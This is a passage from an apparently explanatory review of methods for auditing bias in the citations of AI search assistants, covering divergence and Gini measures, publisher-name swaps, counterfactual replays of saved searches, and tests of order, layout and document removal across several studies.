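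Short citation lists inflate both divergence measures. An assistant that picks five employment pages at random has an average selection shift of zero, since its errors in the two directions cancel out. But its divergence averages 0.13 bits on the Kullback-Leibler measure and 0.04 on the Jensen-Shannon measure, because every departure from the 3-to-2 ratio counts as positive. If the assistant cites only one page per answer, the averages rise to 0.97 and 0.30 bits, which are higher than the scores for the five one-sided links. Ranking assistants by raw divergence would therefore mostly penalise those that cite few pages. An auditor can correct for this by subtracting the average divergence of random draws with the same number of links, which the shuffling test in the previous section already produces.

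News recommendation systems raise a similar problem, since they also choose a few articles from many. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) defines a set of measures for them, based on divergences that give more weight to articles near the top of the list. The most relevant measure, representation, compares the viewpoints in the recommended articles with those in a reference set, such as all the articles available that day. Others measure how well the recommendations match a user's past reading, how much different users see the same stories, how emotional the articles are, and how often people from minority groups appear in them.

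*RADio* lets the target divergence depend on what an editor thinks news is for, so a low divergence is not always good. Some theories of democracy, for example, favour giving marginalised views more than their proportional share. An auditor of AI citations could use the representation measure almost unchanged, with the retrieved pool as the reference set and the declared weights as the target.

### Why concentration says nothing about stance

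Many citation audits report the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index adds up the absolute differences in citation counts between every ordered pair of websites and divides the sum by 2n² times the average count, where n is the number of websites. It is 0 when all the websites have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single website out of many has nearly all of them.

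The formula doesn't include what the pages conclude. If the assistant links to five pages that all answer yes, each on a different website, the index is zero, its best possible value. Five links to a single encyclopedia that explains both sides would score as far more concentrated.

The index also depends on which websites the auditor counts. The employment answer has an index of zero when the auditor counts only the five websites that the assistant cited. If the 20 retrieved pages come from 20 websites and the auditor also counts the 15 that the assistant didn't cite, the index is 0.75. Studies that collect only finished answers have to count only the cited websites, because they have no record of the others that the assistant retrieved.

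### Audits that start from the finished citations

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The citations came from conversations between March and May 2025 on a site where users compare AI search tools, so they cover real questions but not the newest models. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. The Gini index for those citations was 0.83 for OpenAI's models, 0.77 for Perplexity's and 0.69 for Google's.

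By another measure, Google's citations were more concentrated than Perplexity's. The 20 most-cited outlets received 31.9% of Google's news citations and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Perplexity's Gini index was higher because its models cited 1,430 different outlets, many of them only once or twice, compared with 881 for Google. A tool can therefore score worse on inequality partly because it cites more small outlets.

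Yang also reports a "pronounced liberal bias". He used a scale based on which outlets Democratic and Republican voters shared on Twitter, and counted most outlets as centrist. The table below lists his shares of left-leaning and right-leaning citations, and the last two columns show the Citation Preference Index calculated from them.

| Provider | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Index without centrist outlets | Index with centrist outlets in the total |
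|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | +96 | +14 |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | +94 | +26 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | +90 | +22 |

OpenAI's models look the most one-sided when the auditor excludes centrist outlets and the least one-sided when they are included. Including them is better for most purposes, since a list with six links to the news agency Reuters and one to a left-leaning magazine is not left-wing overall. Audits of stance should likewise include pages with mixed findings.

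All three providers cited far more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets, whichever version of the score the auditor uses, but that doesn't establish that the models favoured those outlets when choosing what to cite. The score of the finished citations is the pool's score plus the selection shift, and Yang's data contain only the total. A score of +26 could come from a pool at +26 with no selection shift, a balanced pool with a shift to the left, or a pool at +50 with a shift to the right. Yang acknowledges that the models' queries, the search systems and the choice of citations could all contribute.

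Changing the reference point can reverse the result. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week and compared the outlets with those in Google News. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet linked to more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash linked to slightly more left-leaning ones. This is compatible with Yang's finding, because a model's links can be to the right of Google News and still to the left of the average American voter. Google News is a useful comparison for someone deciding where to read the news, but it isn't the list of pages that the models retrieved.

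Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 distinct pages. Across all four tools, the Gini index of citations per website was 0.68, and the 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of citations. The index for each tool alone was lower, from 0.492 for Copilot to 0.648 for ChatGPT. The combined index is higher because popular websites are cited by all four tools, while most other websites still have only one or two citations. ChatGPT cited the most pages, which may explain part of its higher index.

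The study's main finding was that about 16% of the cited pages whose text could be collected were probably AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The study covered only cited pages, so these figures don't show that Copilot's model favoured AI-generated ones. If 40% of the pages it retrieved were AI-generated, for example, such pages would be underrepresented among its citations.

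These studies are still useful because what users see matters whatever caused it. They can also help developers decide where to investigate. But if the search system causes the slant, changing how the model selects its citations would do little to reduce it.

### How labels can distort the result

Every measure of stance or political leaning depends on someone labelling the pages, and the most convenient labels describe outlets rather than articles. A left-leaning newspaper can report a study finding that a policy the left supports reduces employment, and an auditor who relied on the newspaper's rating would probably label the article as evidence that it doesn't. An outlet's news pages and editorials can also lean in different directions. In Groseclose and Milyo's study, the Wall Street Journal had the most liberal news pages, though they describe its editorials as conservative.

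Problems in older measures of bias can also affect new audits that use outlet ratings. Dai and colleagues took the labels for their experiment from AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news outlets. AllSides says it takes Groseclose's findings into account, along with other methods. The problems Nyhan suspected in the think-tank scores could therefore have a small effect on a study of language models two decades later.

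Labels based on who cites or shares a source can reflect a single dispute. In Groseclose and Milyo's data, the American Civil Liberties Union, which most people consider liberal, came out almost exactly at the centre. Conservatives in Congress often cited its opposition to a campaign finance bill, and Senator Mitch McConnell alone accounted for more than an eighth of the citations of the group.

Scales built for one country also work poorly elsewhere. Yang's scale rates outlets by which American voters shared them on Twitter, and it classes the Spanish newspaper El País, the French newspaper Le Monde, the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina as left-leaning. These ratings reveal little about the outlets' positions in their own countries. El País, Le Monde and RBC alone supplied about a quarter of the left-leaning citations from OpenAI's models. Someone who asks a question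 in Spanish and gets a link to El País has not necessarily received a partisan source. For a question such as whether a policy reduces employment, an auditor should label each page by what it concludes rather than by political leaning.

Labelling thousands of pages by hand is expensive, so auditors often use language models. Dai and colleagues found that models could identify an outlet's political leaning almost perfectly from its name but did poorly when given only the article's text. A model given both may be repeating the outlet's reputation. Removing the name prevents this, but the auditor then needs to check that the model can judge political leaning from the text alone.

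Automatic labels can produce totals that look reliable even when some of the individual labels are wrong. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested two AI-text detectors on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. One detector flagged 72 articles and the other flagged 73, but they disagreed on 19 articles. If all the articles were in fact AI-generated, each detector missed about 30%. The researchers therefore treat their 16% figure as a lower bound.

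Random labelling errors make a real bias look smaller. If a labeller is right about 80% of yes pages and 80% of no pages, the employment pool will appear to be 56% yes instead of 60%, and the five yes links will appear to be 80% yes instead of 100%. The measured shift is then 24 percentage points instead of 40.

Errors that affect cited and uncited pages differently are worse, because they can make an unbiased assistant look biased. Suppose an assistant retrieves 12 yes pages and 8 no pages, and cites 3 yes pages and 2 no pages, which matches the pool exactly. The labeller has the full text of those five pages but only short extracts from the rest. Studies that find no effect may state their result less prominently, so the labeller marks three of the six uncited no pages as neutral, and the auditor drops them. The pool now appears to be 71% yes, and the assistant appears to favour no by 11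 points. The labeller should receive the same amount of text for every page and shouldn't know which pages the assistant cited.

The model under audit shouldn't do the labelling either. If it also rates the pages' quality, it may rate the kinds of pages it tends to cite higher, which would move the weighted target towards its own selections. Human labellers have preferences too, so Groseclose and Milyo hired research assistants so that supporters of Al Gore and of George W. Bush each coded about half of the data. An audit of the employment question could have supporters and opponents of the policy label the same sample of pages, then report how much the selection shift changes between the two sets of labels.

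## Changing who appears to have published a document

Balance measures can show that an assistant's citations lean one way, but not why. In the employment example, suppose most of the yes pages come from national newspapers and most of the no pages from university websites. Five yes links could then reflect a preference for newspapers rather than for the yes answer. An auditor can test this by changing only the publishers' names.

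A label swap is a kind of counterfactual replay, in which the auditor changes one declared feature of a saved search record and has the model answer again. In a label swap, that feature is the publisher's name. The text and position of each document stay the same, so any consistent change in what the model cites must come from the names.

### How a label swap works

The basic version uses pairs of documents:

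1. Choose two documents from different publishers that answer the question about equally well.
2. Mask the publishers' names wherever they occur in the text, so that the text can't contradict a new label.
3. Show the model both documents with their true labels and record which one it cites.
4. Show them again in the opposite order.
5. Exchange the labels and repeat both orders.
6. Do the same with many pairs, and average how often the model cites each name.

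An invented example shows why the auditor needs all four presentations. A model has to cite either article P or article Q, and each starts with a 50% chance. P is better written, which adds 10 percentage points to its chance. Coming first adds 5 points to either article's chance, and having a famous newspaper's name instead of a local website's adds 8.

| Order | Article with the famous name | Model cites P | Model cites the famous name |
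|---|---|---|---|
| P first | P | 73% | 73% |
| Q first | P | 63% | 63% |
| P first | Q | 57% | 43% |
| Q first | Q | 47% | 53% |

The famous name wins an average of 58% of the time across the four presentations, which is 50% plus its 8-point advantage. The effects of writing and position cancel out because each helps the famous name in two presentations and hurts it in the other two. An auditor who had run only the first presentation would have attributed a 23-point advantage to the name.

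Results can also be reported as the gap between the two names, here 58% minus 42%, or 16 points. That gap doesn't show whether the famous name increases citations or the local one reduces them, but running the pairs without any names helps to tell. The auditor should also rerun the unchanged record several times to measure the noise floor, which is how much citations change when only the model's random sampling changes.

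In the employment example, the auditor would put university names on the yes pages and newspaper names on the no pages. If the assistant then cited mostly no pages, its original preference for yes pages was largely a preference for newspapers. Some swaps produce odd documents, such as a tabloid story under a medical journal's name, and a model may react to the mismatch itself.

### An early test with political news

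Dai and colleagues ran one of the first controlled tests of this kind on citations. They collected 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning report on the same event. Most of the models they tested had finished training before the articles appeared, so they were unlikely to recognise them. GPT-4o wrote a question for each pair that both articles could answer. Human judges checked 50 pairs and rated the two articles equally relevant in 94% of them.

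Each model had to answer the question and cite exactly one article. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and repeated the whole test five times. They then removed the outlets' names and, in a separate run, swapped them. The table gives their Citation Preference Index, which is positive when a model cites more left-leaning articles. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

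| Model | True names | No names | Swapped names | Contribution of the name | Contribution of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

With the true names, every model favoured left-leaning articles. The index ran from 4.97 to 10.64, and the highest value means a split of about 55 to 45.

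Swapping the names reverses the effect of the name and leaves the effect of the text unchanged. Half the difference between the true and swapped results therefore estimates the effect of the name, and half their sum estimates the effect of the text. The results without names provide a check on the text estimates and match them to within about one point.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the outlet matters more than the content, which is true of the three open-weight models and, narrowly, of GPT-4o-mini. But for GPT-4o, the text contributed almost twice as much as the name, and the model still leaned left after the swap. The effects are also small. The largest contribution from names, 7.0 points, would by itself produce a split of only 53.5 to 46.5. A model that could cite both articles instead of having to choose one might show less of a preference.

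The wording of the user's question can matter more than the outlet. The researchers also generated questions from just one of the two articles, which gave each question that article's slant. GPT-4o's index was +24.4 for left-slanted questions and −6.7 for right-slanted ones. Part of this difference is due to relevance, because an article is likely to answer a question written from it.

The effect of the outlet names also changed with the slant of the question. On right-slanted questions, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B cited the right-leaning article less often when it had a left-leaning outlet's name, so they favoured right-leaning outlets. A source preference (a tendency to choose one publisher's items over equally suitable items from another) may therefore depend on who seems to be asking, and an audit that uses only neutral questions could miss this.

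For comparison, the researchers had six search algorithms rank the same articles by how closely each matched the question in wording or meaning. Swapping the names changed the index by at most 1.6 points for these algorithms, compared with 6.5 to 13.9 points for the language models. The language models' sensitivity to names therefore doesn't come from matching text to questions. Commercial search engines also use information about the website itself, so they may behave differently from these algorithms.

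### Newer models with real search results

The models in that experiment are now old, and real search results rarely come in matched pairs. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on live web searches. The 4,822 requests were for products (1,500), accommodation (786) and research papers (2,536). For each request, the model wrote a query and received up to ten results, each with a title, an extract and a web address. It could select any number of them but couldn't open the pages.

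Different websites offer different items, so the researchers only compared results from different websites that met exactly the same user requirements. They had another language model list which requirements each result met, without seeing the source. Its judgements agreed with those of human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

To remove the effect of position, they rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every place. They could then compare how the model treated two results when each was, say, third in the list. A website won a comparison if the model selected its result and not the other. The two websites tied if the model selected both results or neither.

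Simply counting wins would reward websites that happened to face weak competition. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a rating for each competitor from the results of pairwise contests, much as chess ratings account for the strength of a player's opponents. For websites A and B, the chances of the three outcomes are in proportion to these weights:

A wins: exp(A's rating)

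B wins: exp(B's rating)

Tie: t × exp(average of the two ratings)

The software finds the ratings and the value of t that best fit all the comparisons. Suppose A has a rating of 0.5, B has the average rating of 0, and t is 4. The weights are then 1.65, 1 and 5.14, so A wins 21% of comparisons, B wins 13%, and the rest are ties. A's preference score is its win rate minus its loss rate against an average website, or +8 percentage points in this example.

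Every model significantly preferred some websites and avoided others in all three tasks, and these websites were mostly the same across models. In the search for papers, all 12 models preferred the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology (scores from +16 to +47), and avoided Reddit (−21 to −38).

The researchers next tested whether a preferred website could lead a model to choose a worse result. They paired results that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better result met, and counted the comparisons in which the model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the models chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks). When the worse result came from the avoided website and the better one from the preferred website, the figure was only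 2%. For websites that a model neither clearly preferred nor avoided, it was 19%.

| Task | Worse result wins when it has the preferred website | Worse result wins when it has the avoided website | Gap in the label swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 54–97% | 0–10% | 19 to 65 points |
| Accommodation | 50–93% | 0–13% | 3 to 24 points |
| Research papers | 48–70% | 1–9% | 9 to 21 points |

The figures in the first two columns can't be attributed to the websites' names alone, because the results also differed in ways that the requirements didn't capture. This matters especially in the search for papers, where the instructions for listing requirements excluded "is a paper" on the assumption that every result would be one. A Reddit thread about a paper could therefore match the paper itself on every listed requirement, but a model would be right to choose the paper because users had asked for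 papers.

Two further experiments isolated the effect of the websites' names. In one, the researchers hid the web addresses and masked the websites' names in the text, then restored both. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred websites by an average of 5.8 points across 11 models and lowered those of avoided websites by an average of 5.9.

Part of this change could be due to chance, because the researchers had classified websites using the original runs, and websites that look extreme in one set of runs tend to look less extreme in another. But in nine of the 11 models, more than 80% of the change appeared when the researchers restored only the addresses. This comparison uses two new sets of runs, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the change.

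The other experiment swapped labels in all four presentations (last column of the table). The researchers took pairs that met the same requirements, one from a preferred website and one from an avoided website, and exchanged only the addresses. In the search for papers, the gap was significant for every model. GPT-5.6 Luna had a 14-point gap, choosing the same text about 57% of the time with a preferred address and 43% with an avoided one. These gaps are larger than those in the political news test, but Song and colleagues deliberately paired websites each model already preferred with ones it avoided.

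Only the search for papers resembles choosing evidence, and it produced much smaller gaps than shopping did. In that search, the models were looking for papers on a topic, not deciding which of several conflicting findings to cite. They also had only extracts, which may have made the address more important.

A follow-up test of five models on the shopping requests suggests that names matter more when information is missing. When the extract gave no price, models sometimes chose a retailer because they assumed its price would be low. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced selection of the preferred retailer's product by 3 to 28 points. But for Qwen3.5-27B, selection fell only from 96% to 94%, so missing prices explained very little of that model's preference. An auditor of evidence selection could similarly run the swap once with extracts and once with full pages.

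### Journals, authors and languages

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small, older models on pairs of texts with the same content but attributed to different publishers. The models had to choose the better text in each pair, for instance the news story with higher journalistic standards. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences. Because the texts were equivalent, the publisher's name was almost the only relevant information, so a preference here is less surprising than one in an ordinary answer.

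The researchers also used real articles on 3,855 news events, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning report on each. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and their choices shifted noticeably when the researchers swapped the outlets' names. These results agree with those of Dai and colleagues, but the articles and political ratings in both studies came from AllSides, so any faults in those ratings would affect both.

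Khan and colleagues found that the publisher rankings models stated often differed from those implied by their choices, so asking a model which publishers it prefers is not a good substitute for these experiments. The form of a publisher's name can also affect the choice. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw its X handle, @apfactcheck.

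Labels can also describe a document's author as a human or a language model. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on three older models, using questions with ten retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. In one condition, a human had written the document with the answer and Llama 3 had rewritten the other nine.

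When Llama 3 answered these questions, 59.9% of its citations were to the correct document with the true labels, 53.5% without labels, and 44.8% with reversed labels. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with smaller differences. When the correct document was the AI-written one, reversing the labels increased the share of correct citations, because the correct document then had the "human" label. All three models favoured documents marked as human, whoever had written them. Abolghasemi and colleagues found the same preference when they put the labels on the original documents, without any AI rewriting.

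Language is harder to study in this way because translation changes the text as well as its apparent origin. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models a statement with a missing citation and several documents, one of which supported it. They translated the supporting document into each of eight languages and left the others in English. For questions in English, the models' accuracy in choosing the correct document fell by an average of 8 points when that document was in Spanish and 24 points when it was in Swahili.

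Some of this drop probably reflects poor comprehension or poor translation, especially for Swahili. But there is also evidence of a preference for the user's language. The researchers also asked the questions in the other languages. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the language of the question and the rest were in English.

In a separate test with one relevant and one irrelevant document, models were more likely to cite the irrelevant document when it was in English and the relevant one was not. Ki and colleagues take this as evidence that language can outweigh relevance. A stricter test would keep every document in English and change only a note giving its original language. If a model still avoided documents marked "translated from Swahili", trouble reading them could not be the reason.

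### When a preference for a publisher is justified

Swapping the publisher's name on a document can show that the name affects a model's choice, but not that the choice is biased, because a publisher's record is evidence about whether its next article is right. If a medical journal and an anonymous blog report conflicting results in equal detail, a careful reader will trust the journal more. Dai and colleagues advise against simply hiding outlet names, since a model that can't see them may cite unreliable websites more often.

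A large effect in a label swap can result from a reasonable preference for the more reliable publisher, even if the difference in reliability is small. Suppose publisher A is right 90% of the time and publisher B 70%, their errors are independent, and they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question in equally good texts. The odds that A is right are (0.9 × 0.3) to (0.1 × 0.7), or nearly 4 to 1. A model that can cite only one of them should choose A every time, which would produce the largest possible gap in a label swap, 100 points. The same would be true if B were right 89% of the time.

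To measure how much a model trusts a publisher's name, the auditor has to find what other differences the name can outweigh. Song and colleagues did a version of this by pairing results that differed by one requirement. To apply this to evidence, raters who can't see the publisher could score each text from 1 to 5. The auditor would then find how much higher B's text has to score than A's before the model is equally likely to choose either. If B's text has to score two points higher, A's name is worth two points of quality to the model.

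The auditor can compare that figure with the publishers' measured accuracy. Suppose fact-checkers examine a large sample of articles from both publishers. They find that each extra point of quality doubles the odds that an article's main claim is correct, and that at equal quality an article from A has 1.5 times the odds of one from B. A's name is then worth about 0.6 points, because 2 to the power of 0.6 is about 1.5. The model's preference for A's name is more than three times as large as A's record supports. A preference of about 0.6 points would look justified.

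None of the experiments above made this comparison. Khan and colleagues took no position on whether the preferences they found were desirable. Dai and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the outlets were, so their results can't show whether the left-leaning ones deserved more trust.

Song and colleagues found that, among the 20 websites that appeared most often in each model's search for papers, those with higher preference scores also had results that met more of the users' requirements on average (correlation 0.68). The preferences therefore have some basis in what the websites offer, although a result can meet a user's requirements without being accurate. A website's good average is also a weak reason for a model to choose a worse result from it when the model can see that a better one is available.

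Fact-checkers may examine famous publishers more often, which can bias accuracy records, and a small publisher may have too few checked articles for a reliable estimate. A publisher's record in one field may also be a poor guide to its accuracy in another, so the auditor should measure accuracy by subject where possible.

Another test, which doesn't require accuracy data, is whether changing the publisher's name has less effect when the model can read more of the document. A reader who has examined a study's methods learns less from the journal's name, so if the model's trust in a publisher is justified, the name should influence it less with full pages than with extracts. If the effect stays the same, the model is probably using the name in place of the content.

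The other test is whether the model responds sensibly to facts about the publisher, and some of Khan and colleagues' results look sensible. The New England Journal of Medicine's name won 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Models also consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

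Other results are hard to defend. Some models preferred news sources with more social media followers, while others preferred those with fewer. Models also treated a source's age differently depending on whether the label gave its founding year or its age in years. Both labels contain the same information, so no publisher's record could justify the difference. In the experiment by Abolghasemi and colleagues, the labels gave no information about which document contained the answer, yet reversing them led to citations of the wrong documents.

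Even a justified preference can make the citations unrepresentative. Suppose a pool has ten pages each from publishers A and B, and the auditor's declared weights, based on accuracy, are 1.2 for each A page and 1 for each B page. A's target share of citations is then 12/22, or 55%. A model that always chooses the more reliable publisher would cite only A, putting A's share 45 points above the target. Each choice is defensible by itself, but if A's pages mostly answer yes and B's mostly answer no, the reader sees one side of the evidence. Trying another assistant may not help much, since the 12 models that Song and colleagues tested largely preferred the same websites.

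## Changing the order, layout or mix of the retrieved documents

A label swap changes only a publisher's name, but an auditor can change anything else the model reads in the same way. Changing the order of the results tests whether the model cites whatever comes first, and changing a page's layout tests whether headings and lists make the model more likely to cite it. Changing how many pages answer yes and how many answer no tests whether the mix of citations changes at all when the retrieved evidence does.

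### How a counterfactual replay works

The auditor saves a whole search session, including the question, the model's queries, the lists of results and the text of each page. The auditor then replays it with live search switched off and one thing changed, so any difference between the two answers can't come from the search returning different results.

When an audit changes one feature of the retrieved documents, everything else in the record has to stay the same. *CITECHOICE*, the GPT-5.4 experiment on everyday questions, checked this with hashes, short codes computed from a text that change if even one character does. Its software was set to block any replay in which something other than the declared feature had changed, and all 452 replays passed.

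### Swapping two pages that support the same fact

Before the researchers changed anything, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those that first appeared at rank 5. These rates don't show whether the model cited the top pages more often because of their position or because of their other characteristics.

To separate the two, the researchers looked for pairs of pages that the model could cite equally well. Before any search, they listed the facts that a good answer to each question needed. Another model, Grok 4.3, then looked for exact quotations supporting those facts in 1,465 of the retrieved documents, without seeing their titles, websites or ranks. Two pages formed a pair if the same search had returned both and both supported the same fact. The researchers chose one pair per question without looking at which pages GPT-5.4 had cited, and replayed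 113 pairs. A human reviewer later confirmed that both pages supported the same fact in 103 of them.

GPT-5.4 answered four times for each pair of pages, with the pages in either order and one of them, the target, formatted either as continuous prose or with headings and lists.

Putting the target above its rival raised the target's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9), but this increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a follow-up with 56 other pairs, the effect was 0.0 points (−5.4 to 5.4).

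These effects are much smaller than the 42.3-point gap between ranks 1 and 5, but the figures are not fully comparable because many of the swapped pages were fewer than four places apart. Only ten pairs in the main test were at ranks 1 and 5. Swapping those changed citation rates by 30 points, but the effect was close to zero for nine such pairs in the follow-up. With only nineteen pairs and conflicting results, it is unclear how much moving a page from fifth to first matters. The experiment as a whole still suggests that position explains much less than the original citation rates imply.

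Chen and Koudas ran a similar test on the small models in their study. They showed each model eight real sources for each of 100 questions, in eight different orders. GPT-5.4 nano cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited it in 57% to 59% of answers wherever it appeared. Position effects differ between models, so an auditor has to measure them for the model under audit.

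An auditor who sees only finished answers can easily mistake the quality of top-ranked pages for an effect of their position. In the employment example, the search ranking alone could explain the five yes links. To test this, an auditor could move the seven lowest-ranked no pages to the top of the list and have the assistant answer again. If it still cited five yes pages, their position would not be the reason.

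### Layout and the noise floor

Page layout had a clearer effect on how many times GPT-5.4 cited a page than on whether it cited the page at all. GPT-5.4 cited the target page 0.50 more times per answer when the page had headings and lists than when it was written as prose (0.20 to 0.84), and this difference remained significant after correction. The total number of citations did not rise, and the rival page lost almost none, so the extra citations probably came at the expense of other sources. In one pair, both pages came from the US State Department's travel website and gave the same rule about passport validity. GPT-5.4 never cited the target as prose but cited it three or four times with headings and lists, and it cited the rival every time.

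The chance that the target received at least one citation rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4. With this many pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more, so a modest effect remains possible.

It is also unclear which feature of the structured version led to the extra citations, because Grok wrote both versions and they differed in wording as well as layout. The researchers therefore tried keeping every word of the prose and putting each sentence on its own line in a list. Across all 113 pairs, this raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 percentage points. In a subset that they ran twice, it lowered the chance by 1.7 points the first time and 8.3 the second.

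Layout matters in an audit of stance if it differs between the sides. If the yes pages are news articles with clear headings and the no pages are research papers that reach the model as unbroken text, the yes pages could receive more links because of layout alone. An auditor can check this by converting every page to the same plain format and having the assistant answer again from the converted pages.

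The two runs of the mechanical change disagreed partly because the model's citations vary by chance. When the researchers regenerated 120 answers with nothing changed, GPT-5.4 switched between citing and not citing the target in 15% of them. The number of citations to the target stayed the same in only 62%. These rates are the noise floor for that experiment, so if an auditor reordered the results and 17% of answers switched, the new order would have made almost no difference.

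Averages are more stable than single decisions. Across 30 groups of related questions, the average benefit of the structured version was 0.54 citations in the first run and 0.55 in the second. But when the model answered only once per condition, random sampling accounted for an estimated 45% of the variation in the effect between groups.

### Why two-document tests give different results

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusions about order and layout. They ran 252,000 trials on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each trial, they gave a model two versions of a product review that differed in one of 18 ways and recorded which one it cited first. When only the position differed, the models cited the earlier document first almost every time. Changes in formatting had no consistent effect.

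Differences in the number of links per answer probably explain much of the disagreement about position. About 86% of the answers in the two-document trials linked to only one page, and a model that has to choose between two equivalent documents has little basis for the choice except their order. In *CITECHOICE*, the instructions required a citation for every factual sentence, so both pages in a pair could easily receive one. Consumer assistants probably fall in between, since ChatGPT averages about four links per answer. An auditor should therefore replay answers under the product's usual citation instructions, because asking for more citations could make position seem less important than it is for users.

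Vishwakarma and colleagues also found that at least four of the six models preferred confident wording to hedged wording. The hedging was extreme, with phrases such as "might possibly", but the result still matters for research evidence because a careful study often qualifies its findings, while a news report about it may not. A model that favours confident text could cite the report and leave out the study, whichever side they support.

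### Removing documents

Changing the mix of documents helps the auditor test more directly whether the assistant chooses evidence representatively. The simplest change is to remove one document and see whether the answer or its citations change.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, turn this into a score for each document:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the cited set

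Each change is scored from 0, when the two versions of the answer are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Comparing the scores with the citations sorts the documents into four groups, according to whether each document was cited and whether it influenced the answer. In the worked example, one cited document had little influence, while seven uncited documents changed the answer.

That example can't show how common such mismatches are. Faizan and Alharthi tested 7,405 questions but switched off the removal step for the full run because it would have taken about ten times as much computing. Their rule also labels a document influential if its score passes a minimum and is at or above the median for that question. With ten documents and at most two citations, the rule will usually label at least three uncited documents influential. A better threshold would be the noise floor, which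 the auditor can measure by regenerating the answer with nothing removed.

Asking a model which document mattered is a poor substitute for removing documents and checking how the answer changes. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one in turn. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing, since each question had about nine documents.

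Removing one document at a time can miss the influence of a group. If six pages supporting a yes answer all report the same working paper, removing any one of them may not change the assistant's answer, so the auditor should also remove all six together.

When an auditor removes cited pages, the most useful thing to check is which pages the assistant cites instead. Suppose the auditor removes the five yes pages that the assistant cited, leaving 7 yes pages and 8 no pages. If the assistant again cites five yes pages, a preference for the original five can't explain it. A uniform draw of five from the remaining 15 pages would contain only yes pages 0.7% of the time (21 of 3,003 possible sets). The auditor should also shuffle the order, since the remaining yes pages may still rank higher than the no pages.

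### Exchanging the two sides

A mirrored test compares two sets of documents that favour opposite sides but are otherwise as similar as possible. Usman (2026) used such sets in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* to find out how easily one-sided evidence changes a model's decisions.

The documents were synthetic posts about remote work. A model read either five posts favouring office work or five favouring remote work. The two sets were matched for how strongly they took a side and how heated their language was. The model then made six decisions on matters such as hiring and office investment, each scored 0 for the pro-office option, 1 for a hybrid and 2 for the remote option. The difference in average score between the two sets measured how much the posts changed the model's decisions.

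Usman then repeated the test with 45 different documents at a time. For three open-weight models not used to design the test, this gave 18 combinations of model and decision. The effects of five documents predicted the effects of 45 with a rank correlation of 0.855, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the combinations identically. The five-document test flagged nine of the 13 combinations that had a sizeable effect in the 45-document test, and raised no false alarms. It can therefore identify a model that one-sided evidence sways, but a negative result doesn't prove that a model is resistant.

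In a separate experiment, the choice of posts mattered more than their order. When Llama 3.2-3B read mostly office-leaning posts, 34 of its 50 decisions moved from remote to hybrid work. Reordering the same 50 posts had no significant effect. Another small model, Gemma 4 e4b, chose the hybrid option in all 300 trials, whatever it read.

These results come from one subject and concern decisions rather than citations. They may also apply less to stronger models. In three versions of GPT-5.6 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the short test again ranked the effects well, but none of the 45 documents had an individually significant effect after correction.

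The same idea would be useful for citations. In the employment example, the auditor could build a second pool with 8 yes pages and 12 no pages, matched to the first for quality, length and rank. An assistant that cited five yes pages from the first pool would be following the majority if it cited five no pages from the second, and favouring yes regardless of the majority if it cited five yes pages again.

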